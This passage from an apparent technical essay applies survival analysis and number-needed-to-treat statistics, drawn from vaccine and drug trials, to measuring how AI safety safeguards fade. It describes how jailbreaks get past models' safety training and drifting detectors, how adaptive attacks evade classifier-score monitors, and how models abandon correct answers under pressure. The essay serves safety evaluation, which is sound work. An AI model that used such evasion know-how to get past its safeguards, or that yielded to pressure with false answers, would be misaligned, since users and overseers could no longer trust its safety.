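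Longer follow-up of the same vaccine found that its effect reversed in some children. Olotu, Fegan and colleagues (2016), in *Seven-Year Efficacy of RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine among Young African Children*, studied 447 children in Kilifi, Kenya, who had received either RTS,S or a rabies vaccine as a control. Efficacy against all episodes fell from 35.9% in the first year to 3.6% in the seventh. In the fifth year, vaccinated children in areas with above-average exposure to malaria had 43.5% more episodes than the control children there. A likely explanation is that vaccinated children develop natural immunity later because they are exposed to fewer parasites while the vaccine protects them.

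Olotu and colleagues subtracted the episode rate in the vaccinated group from the rate in the control group for each year, then added up the differences. Over seven years, the vaccine prevented 718 episodes per 1,000 children in the low-exposure group, an NNV of 1.4. The high-exposure group had 141 extra episodes per 1,000 children vaccinated, or one for every seven. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,210 extra episodes to 906 prevented, and the researchers had not planned the split by exposure. The reversal in the fifth year has stronger statistical support than the seven-year total.

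An ordinary survival curve would not have shown most of this, because it counts only each child's first episode. Efficacy over seven years was 27.0% against first episodes but only 4.4% against all episodes. A safeguard evaluation that records only whether a user has ever come to harm similarly misses any later harm to the same user.

### When protection fades but the NNV improves

The number needed to treat for the current period can improve even while protection fades, if the baseline risk rises fast enough. Ison, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy and Safety of Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV) Prefusion F Protein Vaccine*, followed about 25,000 people aged 60 and over through two winters of RSV, a common respiratory virus. In the first season, 10 of 12,469 vaccinated people developed lower respiratory disease from RSV, against 47 of 12,498 on placebo. In the second, 20 of the 4,991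 people who had received a single dose developed it, against 92 of 10,033 on placebo.

On these raw counts, which ignore differences in follow-up time, efficacy fell from 79% in the first season to 56% in the second, and the NNV fell from 338 to 194. Although the vaccine had become weaker, each dose prevented more illness because the disease was more than twice as common in the second season's placebo group.

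The trial also shows why an NNT for the current period isn't enough to decide whether to renew a fading intervention. Ison and colleagues gave 4,966 participants a second dose before the second season, and 20 of them fell ill, almost exactly the same proportion as after one dose. The NNV of 194 compares vaccinated people with people who never had the vaccine. The decision about a second dose depends on a comparison with people who had one dose, and the trial found no benefit in that comparison.

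Renewing the effect seems to work better for the malaria vaccine. In *Sustained efficacy of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine over 50 months of follow-up*, efficacy over 50 months was 18% in children who had a single booster and 36% to 42% in the groups with yearly boosters, although the confidence intervals overlap.

Protection can also last for many years. *Final analysis of the ZOE-LTFU trial to 11 years post-vaccination* (Strezova, Díez Domingo and colleagues, 2025) found that a newer shingles vaccine was still 82.0% effective in the eleventh year. From about the sixth year on, vaccinated people had 1.8 cases per 1,000 person-years, compared with an expected 8.7, so the NNV for one year was about 145. The older live vaccine faded faster. It prevented 62.0% of cases in the first year, 43.1% in the fifth and 30.6% in the sixth, according to *Update on Recommendations for Use of Herpes Zoster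 Vaccine*.

The 8.7 is a projection from the placebo groups of the original trials, because the placebo recipients had since been offered the vaccine, leaving no unvaccinated group. The yearly efficacy estimates also varied, dropping to 73.7% in year 9 and 71.7% in year 10 before returning to 82.0%. If the study had ended a year earlier, the vaccine would have appeared to be wearing off.

### Fading that is only apparent

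Ioannou, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of the 2024–2025 KP.2 COVID-19 vaccines in the United States*, compared 538,631 vaccinated US veterans with matched veterans who had not had that season's vaccine. Effectiveness against infection was 31% over the first 60 days, 22% over the first 120 days and 17% over the full follow-up of up to 232 days. The number needed to vaccinate (NNV) for the full period was 649.

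These percentages are cumulative, so the strong early protection raises the later ones. If infections among the unvaccinated occurred at a steady rate, effectiveness was about 14% between days 61 and 120 and 10% after that.

New virus variants were one possible cause. But people vaccinated late in the season, when newer variants were circulating, had no less protection over their first 60 or 90 days than people vaccinated early. This suggests that protection faded with time since vaccination rather than with the calendar date. The same comparison could help a developer work out whether a safeguard weakens as each user gains experience with it or for everyone at once.

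Ioannou and colleagues also warn that some of the decline may come from the "depletion of susceptibles". The people most likely to catch the virus catch it early, and more of them do so in the unvaccinated group. The unvaccinated people who are still uninfected are then hardier, on average, than the uninfected vaccinated people, so the vaccine appears to weaken even if it protects each person as well as before.

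With attackers, this selection can be strong enough to make a working safeguard look harmful. Suppose half of them are skilled and succeed against an unprotected model at a rate of 1 a month, while the other half are unskilled and succeed at a rate of 0.05 a month. A safeguard permanently halves every attacker's rate. After three months without the safeguard, 5% of the skilled attackers and 86% of the unskilled have yet to succeed. With the safeguard, 22% of the skilled and 93% of the unskilled have yet to succeed.

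Skilled attackers therefore make up about 5% of those still trying against the unprotected model and 19% against the protected one. The average success rate among the remaining attackers is 0.10 a month without the safeguard and 0.12 with it. The hazard ratio has risen from 0.5 to about 1.15, and the current-period NNT has turned negative, although the safeguard still halves every attacker's success rate.

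## Estimating the curve from incomplete follow-up

Developers have to estimate survival curves from incomplete records, unlike in hypothetical examples, where attackers' success rates are known exactly. Users join at different times, close their accounts, or still haven't had an event when follow-up ends. How the analyst handles these gaps can change an NNT more than tenfold.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

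The standard way to estimate a survival curve from such records is the Kaplan–Meier method. It divides follow-up into short steps and works out, for each step, what share of the units still under observation got through without the event. Multiplying these shares gives the survival probability:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ).

Here n is the number of units at risk when a step begins, and d is the number that have the event during it.

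Suppose a company follows six users for six months. Three have a harmful event, one each at the end of months 2, 4 and 6. Two others close their accounts before having an event, one in month 3 and one in month 5. The sixth has had no event when the study ends.

| Month | Users at risk | Harmful events | Accounts closed | Share getting through | Event-free since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
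| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6/6 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5/6 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5/5 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3/3 | 62.5% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 31.3% |

Closing an account doesn't lower the curve, but it makes each later event lower it by more. The event in month 2 lowers the curve by 16.7 percentage points, or one user in six. The event in month 4 lowers it by 20.8 points, because the four remaining users also represent the one who left. By month 6, each of the last two users represents 31.3% of the original group.

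The estimated risk over six months is therefore 69%. Treating the two who left as unharmed would give three events among six users, or 50%, but this assumes they stayed safe after leaving, which nobody observed. Excluding them would give three among four, or 75%, but this ignores the months in which they were safe.

The method assumes that users who leave have the same future risk as those who stay, which the analyst can't confirm from the records. If both users who left had come to harm soon after closing their accounts, the six-month risk would be 83%. If neither had, it would be 50%. The assumption is doubtful when a developer bans accounts for suspicious prompts, since the banned users may have been the closest to succeeding. Treating a ban as an ordinary departure assigns them the lower risk of the users who stayed. If banning is part of the safeguard under test, the analyst should record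 it as a separate outcome and, where possible, check whether the person returns under another name.

Users who join late are easier to handle. If the clock starts on the day of the model's release, a user who signs up in month 4 enters the at-risk column in month 4.

### Common calculation errors

Suissa's invented trial, in which 60% of patients leave before the year is over, shows how much the estimate depends on the method. The patients have an imaginary disease that causes liver failure in almost half of them within a year. During follow-up, liver failure occurs in 230 of the 1,000 patients taking a drug called Fedom, 238 of the 1,000 taking a drug called Feclad and 324 of the 1,000 taking a placebo.

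| Method | One-year NNT, Fedom | One-year NNT, Feclad |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier curves | 6 | 77 |
| Simple proportions | 11 | 12 |
| Events per person-year | 6 | 5 |

The simple proportions divide the failures by the 1,000 patients who started, as if everyone who left had stayed healthy. They make the two drugs look almost identical. Dividing by person-time gives the right answer for Fedom but is wrong by a factor of 15 for Feclad. Suissa notes that the drugs' effects differ greatly between six months and one year. The error for Feclad probably arises because the drug postponed many failures that then happened before the year ended. Both methods give the early months too much weight, because most patients were still under observation then.

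Real trials contain the same mistakes. In a trial of a diuretic in 3,845 very elderly people with high blood pressure, follow-up ranged from zero to 6.5 years. The investigators used events per person-year and reported that 94 patients must be treated for two years to prevent one stroke. Suissa calculates that the number is 63, using the trial's Kaplan–Meier curves, which show strokes in 2.2% of treated patients and 3.8% of the placebo group by two years.

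Hildebrandt and colleagues measured how common such errors were in four leading medical journals between 2003 and 2005. Of the 34 randomised trials that reported an NNT for time-to-event data, only 17 had calculated it properly, and the rest had apparently used simple proportions. Suissa cites a later survey of papers from 2009 in which 60% of the studies with varying follow-up got the NNT wrong.

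The size of the error is hard to predict. Among the trials that Hildebrandt and colleagues could recalculate, one had a published number needed to treat of 39 where the curves gave 38.2, another had 23 instead of 18.2, and a third had 10 instead of 14.7. They conclude that simple proportions cause little error when both groups lose patients at the same rate, but can mislead when one group loses more.

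Unequal loss to follow-up is a serious risk when evaluating AI safeguards, because users quit when a safeguard annoys them. Suppose 2% of users a month come to harm and the safeguard doesn't change this. The company follows every unprotected user for a year, but half the protected users quit after three months. Simple proportions show harm to 21.3% of the unprotected group and 13.6% of the protected group, so the useless safeguard appears to have an NNT of 13. Kaplan–Meier curves would show no difference, provided the users who quit were no more or less at risk than the others.

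Pooling trials of different lengths can also produce a misleading NNT. A meta-analysis of the lung drug tiotropium combined 22 trials lasting 3 to 48 months, with more than 23,000 patients, and reported that 16 patients must take it "over one year" to prevent one exacerbation. Suissa separated the trials by length and found an NNT of 72 in the three-month trials, 15 in the six one-year trials and 250 in the 48-month trials. The published figure was close to the one-year result only by coincidence.

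A constant effect on a common event would make the NNT fall and then rise, but it can't explain all of the change. In the one-year trials, 37.4% of tiotropium patients and 44.2% of placebo patients had an exacerbation. If both hazards stayed constant, the NNT would be about 40 at three months and 18 at 48 months. The longer trials may have enrolled different patients, or the drug may have lost some of its effect. The figures also come from simple proportions, so patients leaving early could have distorted them.

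### Confidence intervals that pass through infinity

Even a correctly calculated NNT can be very uncertain. Altman (1998), in *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat*, notes that the NNT's confidence interval is hard to describe when the difference between treatments is not statistically significant. The over-escalation figures for Qwen3.5-27B had this problem.

*Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH in early breast cancer* uses an example with an absolute risk reduction of 10 percentage points and a 95% interval from −5 to 25, so the NNT is 10. Inverting the two ends of the interval gives −20 and 4, and the correct interval for the NNT includes all values of −20 or lower and 4 or higher. The range from −20 to 4 would be wrong because it leaves out the estimate of 10.

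As the risk reduction falls from 25 points to 10 and then to 1, the NNT rises from 4 to 10 and then to 100, and it grows without limit as the reduction approaches zero. Below zero the treatment causes events, and the number needed to harm falls from infinity to 20 at −5 points. Altman uses NNTB for benefit and NNTH for harm, so the interval is written "NNTH 20 to ∞ to NNTB 4".

Hildebrandt and colleagues found such an interval when they recalculated the NNT from a trial in people with impaired glucose tolerance, a common precursor of diabetes. The trial's investigators had reported that treating 40 patients for 3.3 years would prevent one cardiovascular event. They had divided 32 events by 686 placebo patients and 15 by 682 treated patients, although 3.3 years was only the average follow-up. Hildebrandt and colleagues instead read the risks at 1,200 days off the published curves. These were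 4.10% with placebo and 2.35% with treatment, which gave an NNT of 57.1. Its interval ran from one event prevented per 24.2 patients, through infinity, to one caused per 156.6. The original report gave no interval, and two thirds of the 62 papers with NNTs in the review also omitted it.

Intervals usually matter most at the end of the curve, where few units remain. In the six-user table, the drop from 62.5% to 31.3% depends on what happened to one of the last two people. A developer who takes the NNT from the latest possible date therefore tends to use the least reliable data.

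### Restricted mean survival time

The restricted mean survival time (RMST) is the average event-free time up to a chosen date, and it equals the area under the survival curve up to that date. For the six users, the curve is at 100% for two months, 83.3% for the next two and 62.5% for the last two, which gives an RMST of 4.9 months out of a possible six.

Yang and Yin define an NNT based on this area:

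NNT from RMST = RMST of the control group / (RMST of the treated group − RMST of the control group).

In the atezolizumab trial, the RMST-based NNT improves throughout follow-up while the ordinary NNT gets worse.

| Month | Ordinary NNT | Average event-free months on placebo | Average months gained with atezolizumab | RMST-based NNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 23.9 |
| 12 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
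| 15 | 29.4 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| 21 | 29.4 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 24 | 55.6 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 5.6 |

If 5.6 patients each gain 1.3 event-free months, they gain 7.4 months between them, which is the average event-free time of one placebo patient. Yang and Yin interpret 5.6 as the number of patients who must be treated to prevent one extra event, but the formula can give 5.6 even if no patient avoids the event altogether.

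The RMST uses the whole curve instead of a single point, so a few late events affect it less. At month 24, the 95% interval for the RMST-based NNT runs from 3.3 to 17.5, while the interval for the ordinary NNT passes through infinity. The RMST also counts delaying an event as a benefit. Yang and Yin acknowledge that the ordinary NNT may be better when the goal is survival to a particular date, and that the RMST-based version requires choosing the length of follow-up in advance.

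The RMST-based NNT is weak for monitoring a safeguard because it can keep improving after the protection has ended. Suppose 10% of users come to harm each month, and a safeguard halves this hazard for six months and then stops working completely. At month 6, the protected group has more event-free users, who continue to add event-free time. The RMST-based NNT therefore improves from 6.7 at month 6 to 4.0 at month 24. The ordinary cumulative NNT worsens from 5.2 to 32 over the same period, and the current-period NNT is infinite from month 7 on. The RMST correctly measures what the safeguard has achieved since the start, but a developer who watched only that number would not notice the failure.

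### How selection imitates a fading effect

A hazard ratio for a later year can worsen through selection alone, just as the current-period NNT did in the example of skilled and unskilled attackers. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* describes the problem as a loss of randomisation. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on the first day, but the treatment affects who survives, so the survivors in the two groups can differ after that.

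The best-known statement of the problem is the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's 2010 commentary on the "hazards of hazard ratios". Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) retell and test his argument in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*. Hernán's example was the Women's Health Initiative trial of hormone therapy. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.81 in the first year but about 0.70 after six years, so hormones seemed at first to cause the disease and later to protect against it.

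Hernán attributed this to selection. If hormones are harmful, the most susceptible women who take them have heart attacks early, which leaves a hardier group on hormones than on placebo. The hazard ratio then falls even if the drug does each woman as much harm as before. A protective intervention leaves more susceptible people in the treated group than in the control group, so its benefit appears to fade.

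*How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example that can be calculated by hand. Half of a group of breast cancer patients have no other illness and a 2.5% yearly risk of relapse or death. The other half have another illness and a 7.5% yearly risk. A drug halves the yearly risk in both halves of the group. The hazard ratio for all patients together is 0.5 in the first year and 0.51 by the fifth. It would reach 0.61 if the pattern continued for 30 years, even though the drug would still halve every patient's yearly risk.

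The survival curves don't have this problem, because they always compare everyone who started. After five years the drug has raised event-free survival by 5.8 percentage points in the healthier half and by 14.9 in the less healthy half. The gain for the whole group is the average of the two, 10.3 points, which gives a cumulative NNT of 9.7. Dumas and Stensrud therefore recommend reporting effects as differences between survival curves. The same reasoning favours the cumulative NNT over the current-period NNT, at least where selection is strong. But the cumulative NNT responds slowly to a real loss of protection, so neither can replace the other.

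Researchers dispute how strong selection is in practice. Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated trials with the same size, number of events and first-year hazard ratio as the hormone trial, and added a hidden trait that multiplied a woman's risk by 25. Among 6,000 simulated trials, only one produced an overall hazard ratio as low as the real one, 1.24, and none produced a late hazard ratio as low as 0.70. More extreme assumptions made the low overall ratio possible but still unlikely.

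They found other explanations more plausible. In the real trial, 42% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking them, and simulating this produced a clearer decline than hidden susceptibility did. Stopping treatment doesn't explain the whole decline, because the hazard ratio among women who kept taking hormones was 1.50 overall, well below 1.81. Chance may also have contributed, since the 95% interval for the late figure ran from 0.42 to 1.14. Abrahamowicz and colleagues suspect that the harm itself declined with time.

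Their simulations give a rough guide to when selection matters. If fewer than 15% of participants had the event, selection shrank the yearly effects by at most 18% on a logarithmic scale, even when susceptible people had ten times the risk of others. An 18% shrinkage turns a hazard ratio of 2 into about 1.8. The estimate for a true hazard ratio of 2 fell to about 1 by the fourth year when susceptible people made up half the group and had 20 times the risk of others, and more than 60% of participants had the event.

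A safeguard against rare harms to ordinary users is much closer to the mild case. If its current-period NNT gets markedly worse, selection is an unlikely cause. Tests with determined attackers resemble the severe case, because many attackers succeed and their skill varies widely. In these tests, an apparent decline in the safeguard's effect is weak evidence of a real one unless the tester also compares attackers of similar skill or brings in new ones who have not yet tried.

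Selection can also make a stable effect seem to grow. In another example from Dumas and Stensrud, a drug halves a 5% yearly risk in half the patients and does nothing for the other half, whose risk is 10%. The hazard ratio for all patients combined falls from 0.83 in the first year to 0.78 in the fifth, because the patients who don't benefit have events sooner and leave the comparison. Abrahamowicz and colleagues argue that hidden differences in susceptibility can't produce a benefit that increases over time. That seems right if the treatment works equally well for everyone, but not if it works best for those at lowest risk. A filter that stops casual misuse but not experts would have this pattern.

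### Samples and conversation turns as clocks

Researchers have started to apply survival analysis to language models, but they usually measure time in responses or turns, not days. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) counts how many responses a model generates to the same prompt before one is unsafe. If each response is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n responses are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The paper's method also allows for responses that depend on earlier ones, as when an attacker keeps adjusting a prompt.

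Censoring occurs in AI testing because the budget limits how many times each prompt can be sampled. If a prompt produces an unsafe response once in a million attempts, ten samples have one chance in 100,000 of revealing it. When all ten responses are safe, the tester learns only that the first failure comes later. The tester decides how long to follow each prompt, whereas investigators in a clinical trial can't control when patients move away.

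Davidov and colleagues use this freedom. They first train a model to predict how many responses each prompt will produce before a failure. From a separate set of prompts, they sample responses to some, up to a predicted limit, and skip the rest. They give the sampled prompts extra weight to represent the skipped ones. They fix the limits before seeing any responses, so censoring can't depend on whether a failure was about to happen, as it might with account closures. For each new prompt, the method gives a lower bound on the number of responses before a failure, and the bound should be correct for at least 90% of prompts.

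Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 prompts, each the first half of a sentence from a collection designed to provoke toxic text. The small model Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions, and an automatic classifier judged which were toxic. The bounds were correct for close to 90% of prompts at every sampling budget they tried. A simpler way of allocating the samples gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small. The guarantee is an average over all prompts, so it may fail for a particular kind of prompt, and Davidov and colleagues warn that it may also fail if the mix of prompts changes. The experiment did not compare results with and without a safeguard, so it yields no NNT. Running the same prompts with an output filter on and off would produce the two curves needed to calculate the NNT.

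Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, measure time in conversation turns. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions from a set of 700 and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. They then pressured the model for up to eight turns with misleading claims, emotional appeals or supposed expert opinion. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations that stayed correct for all eight turns were censored. The data cover 36,951 turns. Survival is the product of the shares of conversations that get through each turn, as in the Kaplan–Meier table.

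Of the 140 conversations that Li and colleagues held back for testing, 88 ended in a wrong answer. A test that stopped after one question would have counted all 88 as successes. Sudden changes of subject from one prompt to the next raised the hazard, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. The effect varied from turn to turn, so a constant hazard ratio did not describe it well.

More surprisingly, a large total amount of drift since the start of the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt to a shifting conversation. Selection could also explain the result. Conversations that have already survived several changes of subject may involve easier questions or firmer models, and these would have a low hazard even if no model adapted. Total drift also accumulates with each turn, so longer conversations have more of it. An experiment that randomly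 assigned the amount of drift could separate these explanations.

Li and colleagues also turned their survival model into a warning system. It raised an alert before the wrong answer in 76% of failing conversations, typically two turns ahead, and gave a false alarm in 19% of the others. They ran it on finished conversations, so these figures measure how well it predicts failure but not how many failures an intervention would prevent.

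Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, followed AI agents for longer. Their test imitates the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs with eight model families, about one in six ended early.

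At the first step, 6.2% of agents took the reward. Over the remaining 19 steps, the risk averaged about 0.7% a step. These pooled figures combine three patterns. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat risk, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the beginning, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the run. A five-step test would therefore make models with a late peak look safer than they are over 20 steps.

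Selection probably explains part of the drop after the first step. Bogdanov and colleagues gave agents different personas, and the odds of taking the reward at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for those told to act as an adult. Once many of the impatient agents have taken the reward, the average hazard among the rest is lower, even if no agent has become more patient. Taking a reward early is also not a harm, and Bogdanov and colleagues say that their controlled setting is not a proxy for deployment.

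### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training can weaken. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. In October 2025, the company reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

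The meaning of such a percentage depends on whether it counts whole conversations or individual responses. If 95% of conversations stay within the rules, the survival probability at the last turn is 95%. If 95% of responses stay within the rules, and failures are independent, only 36% of 20-turn conversations finish without a failure. Calculating an NNT would also require the failure rate of the same model without the safeguard, over the same number of turns. A safeguard that weakens late in a conversation might have a low NNT at turn 5 but prevent almost no failures at turn 50.

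### Why turns cannot stand in for months

Average use can't reliably convert a result per turn into a result per month, because use is so uneven. Suppose each turn carries a constant risk of one in 1,000, half of users send 10 messages a month, and the other half send 1,000. About 1% of the light users and 63% of the heavy users come to harm that month, or 32% overall. Applying the average of 505 messages to everyone would give 40%.

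Two users who send the same number of messages in a month can also face very different risks, depending on how they divide those messages into conversations. If the risk is one in 10,000 on the first turn and rises by another one in 10,000 with each later turn, a single conversation of 100 turns has a 40% chance of at least one harmful event. Ten conversations of ten turns each have a combined chance of about 5%, because the risk returns to its starting level with each new conversation.

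A turn and a month also expose a safeguard to different kinds of change, which no amount of usage data can correct for. A 20-step test can finish within minutes, while the model, its filters and the publicly known attacks stay the same. Over several months, all of them may change. The 30 million completions from Llama 3.2 1B measure repeated sampling from one fixed model in detail. Another 30 million would make those measurements more precise, but would not show whether a safeguard that works in January still works in June.

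## Attackers, detectors and retraining

Testing whether a safeguard that works in January still works in June requires dated attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 dated jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, and 19,650 harmless prompts. The prompts run from February to December 2023.

### Nine months without an update

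Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. They trained it on the first month of data and left it unchanged for the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Their explanation is that developers keep training their models to resist known jailbreaks, so the ones that still work look less and less like those of the first month. The detector's confidence scores for jailbreaks fell gradually over several months.

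Only about 900 of the jailbreaks have real dates, mostly from online forums. Piet and colleagues simulated the timing of the other 3,000. They took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on which ones worked, and reconstructed the vote counts from archived copies of the site. For each day they drew ten templates at random. Half the draws imitated novices, who favour the templates with the most votes, and half imitated experienced users, who favour those gaining votes fastest. They combined each drawn template with a different harmful request.

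Votes on a website are an imperfect guide to what people sent to chatbots. The 3,000 prompts come from only 76 templates, so one popular template that the detector misses could raise the miss rate for weeks. The prompts date from 2023 and targeted models that are now several generations old. Each is a single message, written by a person and reusable for many harmful requests, so the results may not apply to long conversations or automated attacks.

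Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. An attacker who could test prompts against it would probably find its gaps sooner, so a rise to 5.5% in nine months may be slower than a determined attacker could achieve.

### Why the NNT barely moves

Suppose that every jailbreak attempt would cause harm without the detector, and that every missed attempt still does. If the detector misses a share m of attempts, the absolute risk reduction is 1 − m, and

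NNT = 1 / (1 − m).

| Detector | Missed per 10,000 attempts | NNT per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, at the start | 20 | 1.002 |
| Fixed, nine months later | 550 | 1.058 |
| Retrained every week | 30 | 1.003 |

After nine months, the fixed detector let through more than 27 times as many attempts as at the start, but its NNT had risen by less than 6%. The value of e(t) in the formula for a fading effect fell only from 0.998 to 0.945. An exponential decline at that pace has a half-life of about nine and a half years, while the misses doubled every two months on average.

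Residual risk is far more sensitive to decay than the NNT when a safeguard is strong, but the NNT is more sensitive when the safeguard is weak. For example, if a filter that prevents half of all harm declines until it prevents only 5%, its NNT rises tenfold, from 2 to 20, while the residual risk less than doubles.

Not every missed jailbreak causes harm. Of those the retrained detector missed, 43% did not get a harmful answer from the model Piet and colleagues used for testing. If only 57% of all attempts would cause harm, the NNT rises from 1.76 to 1.86, the same increase of just under 6%.

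A small rise in the baseline risk can hide the detector's decay. If one request in 10,000 is a harmful jailbreak attempt, the NNT over all requests rises from 10,020 to 10,582 as the detector ages over nine months. But if such attempts become 10% more common during that time, the NNT instead falls from 10,020 to 9,620. The safeguard then appears to have improved, although the harm that gets past it has grown from 0.2 to 6 events per million requests.

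The decay is easier to see when counting attackers instead of attempts. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through rises from 2% to 43%, and the NNT rises from 1.02 to 1.76 attackers.

Real attempts are not independent, though. In a public contest in November 2026, described in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break the safeguards of leading models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If attempts were independent, a participant who sent the average of about 1,260 messages would almost certainly succeed at least once. Yet only 26% of participants ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but successes were still concentrated as one would expect if some people find a method that works and keep using it. Converting a per-attempt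 miss rate into a per-attacker risk therefore requires data on who is attacking.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Retraining kept the miss rate low. Each week, Piet and colleagues ran the detector on that week's prompts, treated its labels as correct and trained a new version on all the data so far. People labelled only the first month's prompts. At a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, a detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Having people label every prompt every week did no better.

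Retraining a detector on its own labels works because a slightly altered jailbreak still resembles older ones closely enough for the current detector to catch it. The next version is trained on that example and can recognise prompts that have been altered a little more. But if the detector misses a jailbreak, it labels the prompt harmless, and the next version is trained on that mistake.

These mistakes can outweigh the benefit if there is too little data at the start. The miss rates below are for a threshold that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless prompts.

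| Human-labelled data at the start | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

When the detector started with a week of labelled data and retrained monthly, it missed 4.4%, almost as many as with no retraining. At a looser threshold, with 1% false alarms, weekly retraining from this weak start missed 2.5%, slightly more than the 2.0% missed without retraining. Retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least certain about, to save computation, also cancelled the benefit.

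Like a second dose of the RSV vaccine, retraining needs its own NNT, calculated against the fixed detector. Over the whole period, weekly retraining lowered the miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3%, so it caught one more jailbreak for every 26 attempts. At the start there was no difference between the two detectors, and the NNT was infinite. In the last month the difference was 5.2 percentage points, for an NNT of 19. The benefit of retraining thus grows as the fixed detector gets older, and the falling NNT reflects that detector's decay.

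Self-labelling also works poorly when attacks change suddenly. Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from their data, and the retrained detector caught only 14% and 10% of the prompts that led to harmful answers. They therefore built a second system that tests what a prompt does. If a prompt has drawn a harmful answer, the system replaces the original request with ten other harmful ones and checks whether the model answers those too. This system caught 79% and 51% of the new attacks, and its performance did not drift over the ten months.

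Its weakness is accuracy on familiar attacks. At a 1% false alarm rate, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, while the retrained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag new attacks for human analysts, who could add examples to the detector's training data.

### Deciding when to retrain

Antivirus developers have had this problem for much longer. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware detector trained on the first three months of a 14-month set of timestamped software samples. In the last two months, the detector caught 96.2% of malware without retraining and 99.5% with monthly retraining. On a second data set covering only four months, a detector that wasn't retrained stayed above 99.8% throughout, so decay isn't inevitable over a short period.

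The 14-month test also suggests that unfamiliar malware contributed to the decay. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's samples. The detector caught between 70% and 96% of this unfamiliar malware, depending on the month, and 97% to 99% of the familiar kind. If both detection rates had stayed at the midpoints of these ranges, the change in the mix alone would have raised the overall miss rate from about 2.2% to 4.7%.

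The false alarm rate also drifted. The threshold that should have flagged 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. If a chatbot's filter drifted as much, it would block 6,200 harmless requests per million instead of 1,000. Ordinary users can cause this without any attacker. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a jailbreak detector's threshold depends on the harmless prompts used to set it, and that curated test prompts can differ substantially from real conversations. A developer who responds by loosening the threshold will let more attacks through, so drift in harmless traffic can raise the residual risk.

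Retraining on a fixed schedule is simple but can waste computing power. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares it with retraining only when a statistical test finds that the data have changed. Across 400 experiments, retraining when the test found a change was much more accurate than no retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining on a fixed schedule.

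Similar alarms for language models are at an early stage. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes one that tracks the overall mix of attacks and raises an alert when a new source seems to have appeared, while an ordinary filter continues to screen each prompt. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a monitor that tracks a classifier's scores. It detected the arrival of real jailbreaks in 17 of 20 cases, after an average of about 33 steps. The experimenters introduced the jailbreaks abruptly at a time of their choosing, and a gradual change would probably be harder to detect.

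In the same experiments, attacks optimised against one classifier gave it scores so low that they looked like ordinary safe traffic, so monitoring those scores could not detect them. The attacks had the opposite effect on a different classifier, Llama Guard, and monitoring its scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. All of the runs reused the same 22 examples, so this is weak evidence that a second classifier helps. But it is a good reason not to rely on a safeguard's own scores to decide when to retrain it if attackers can adapt.

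### Evidence that safeguards are holding or improving

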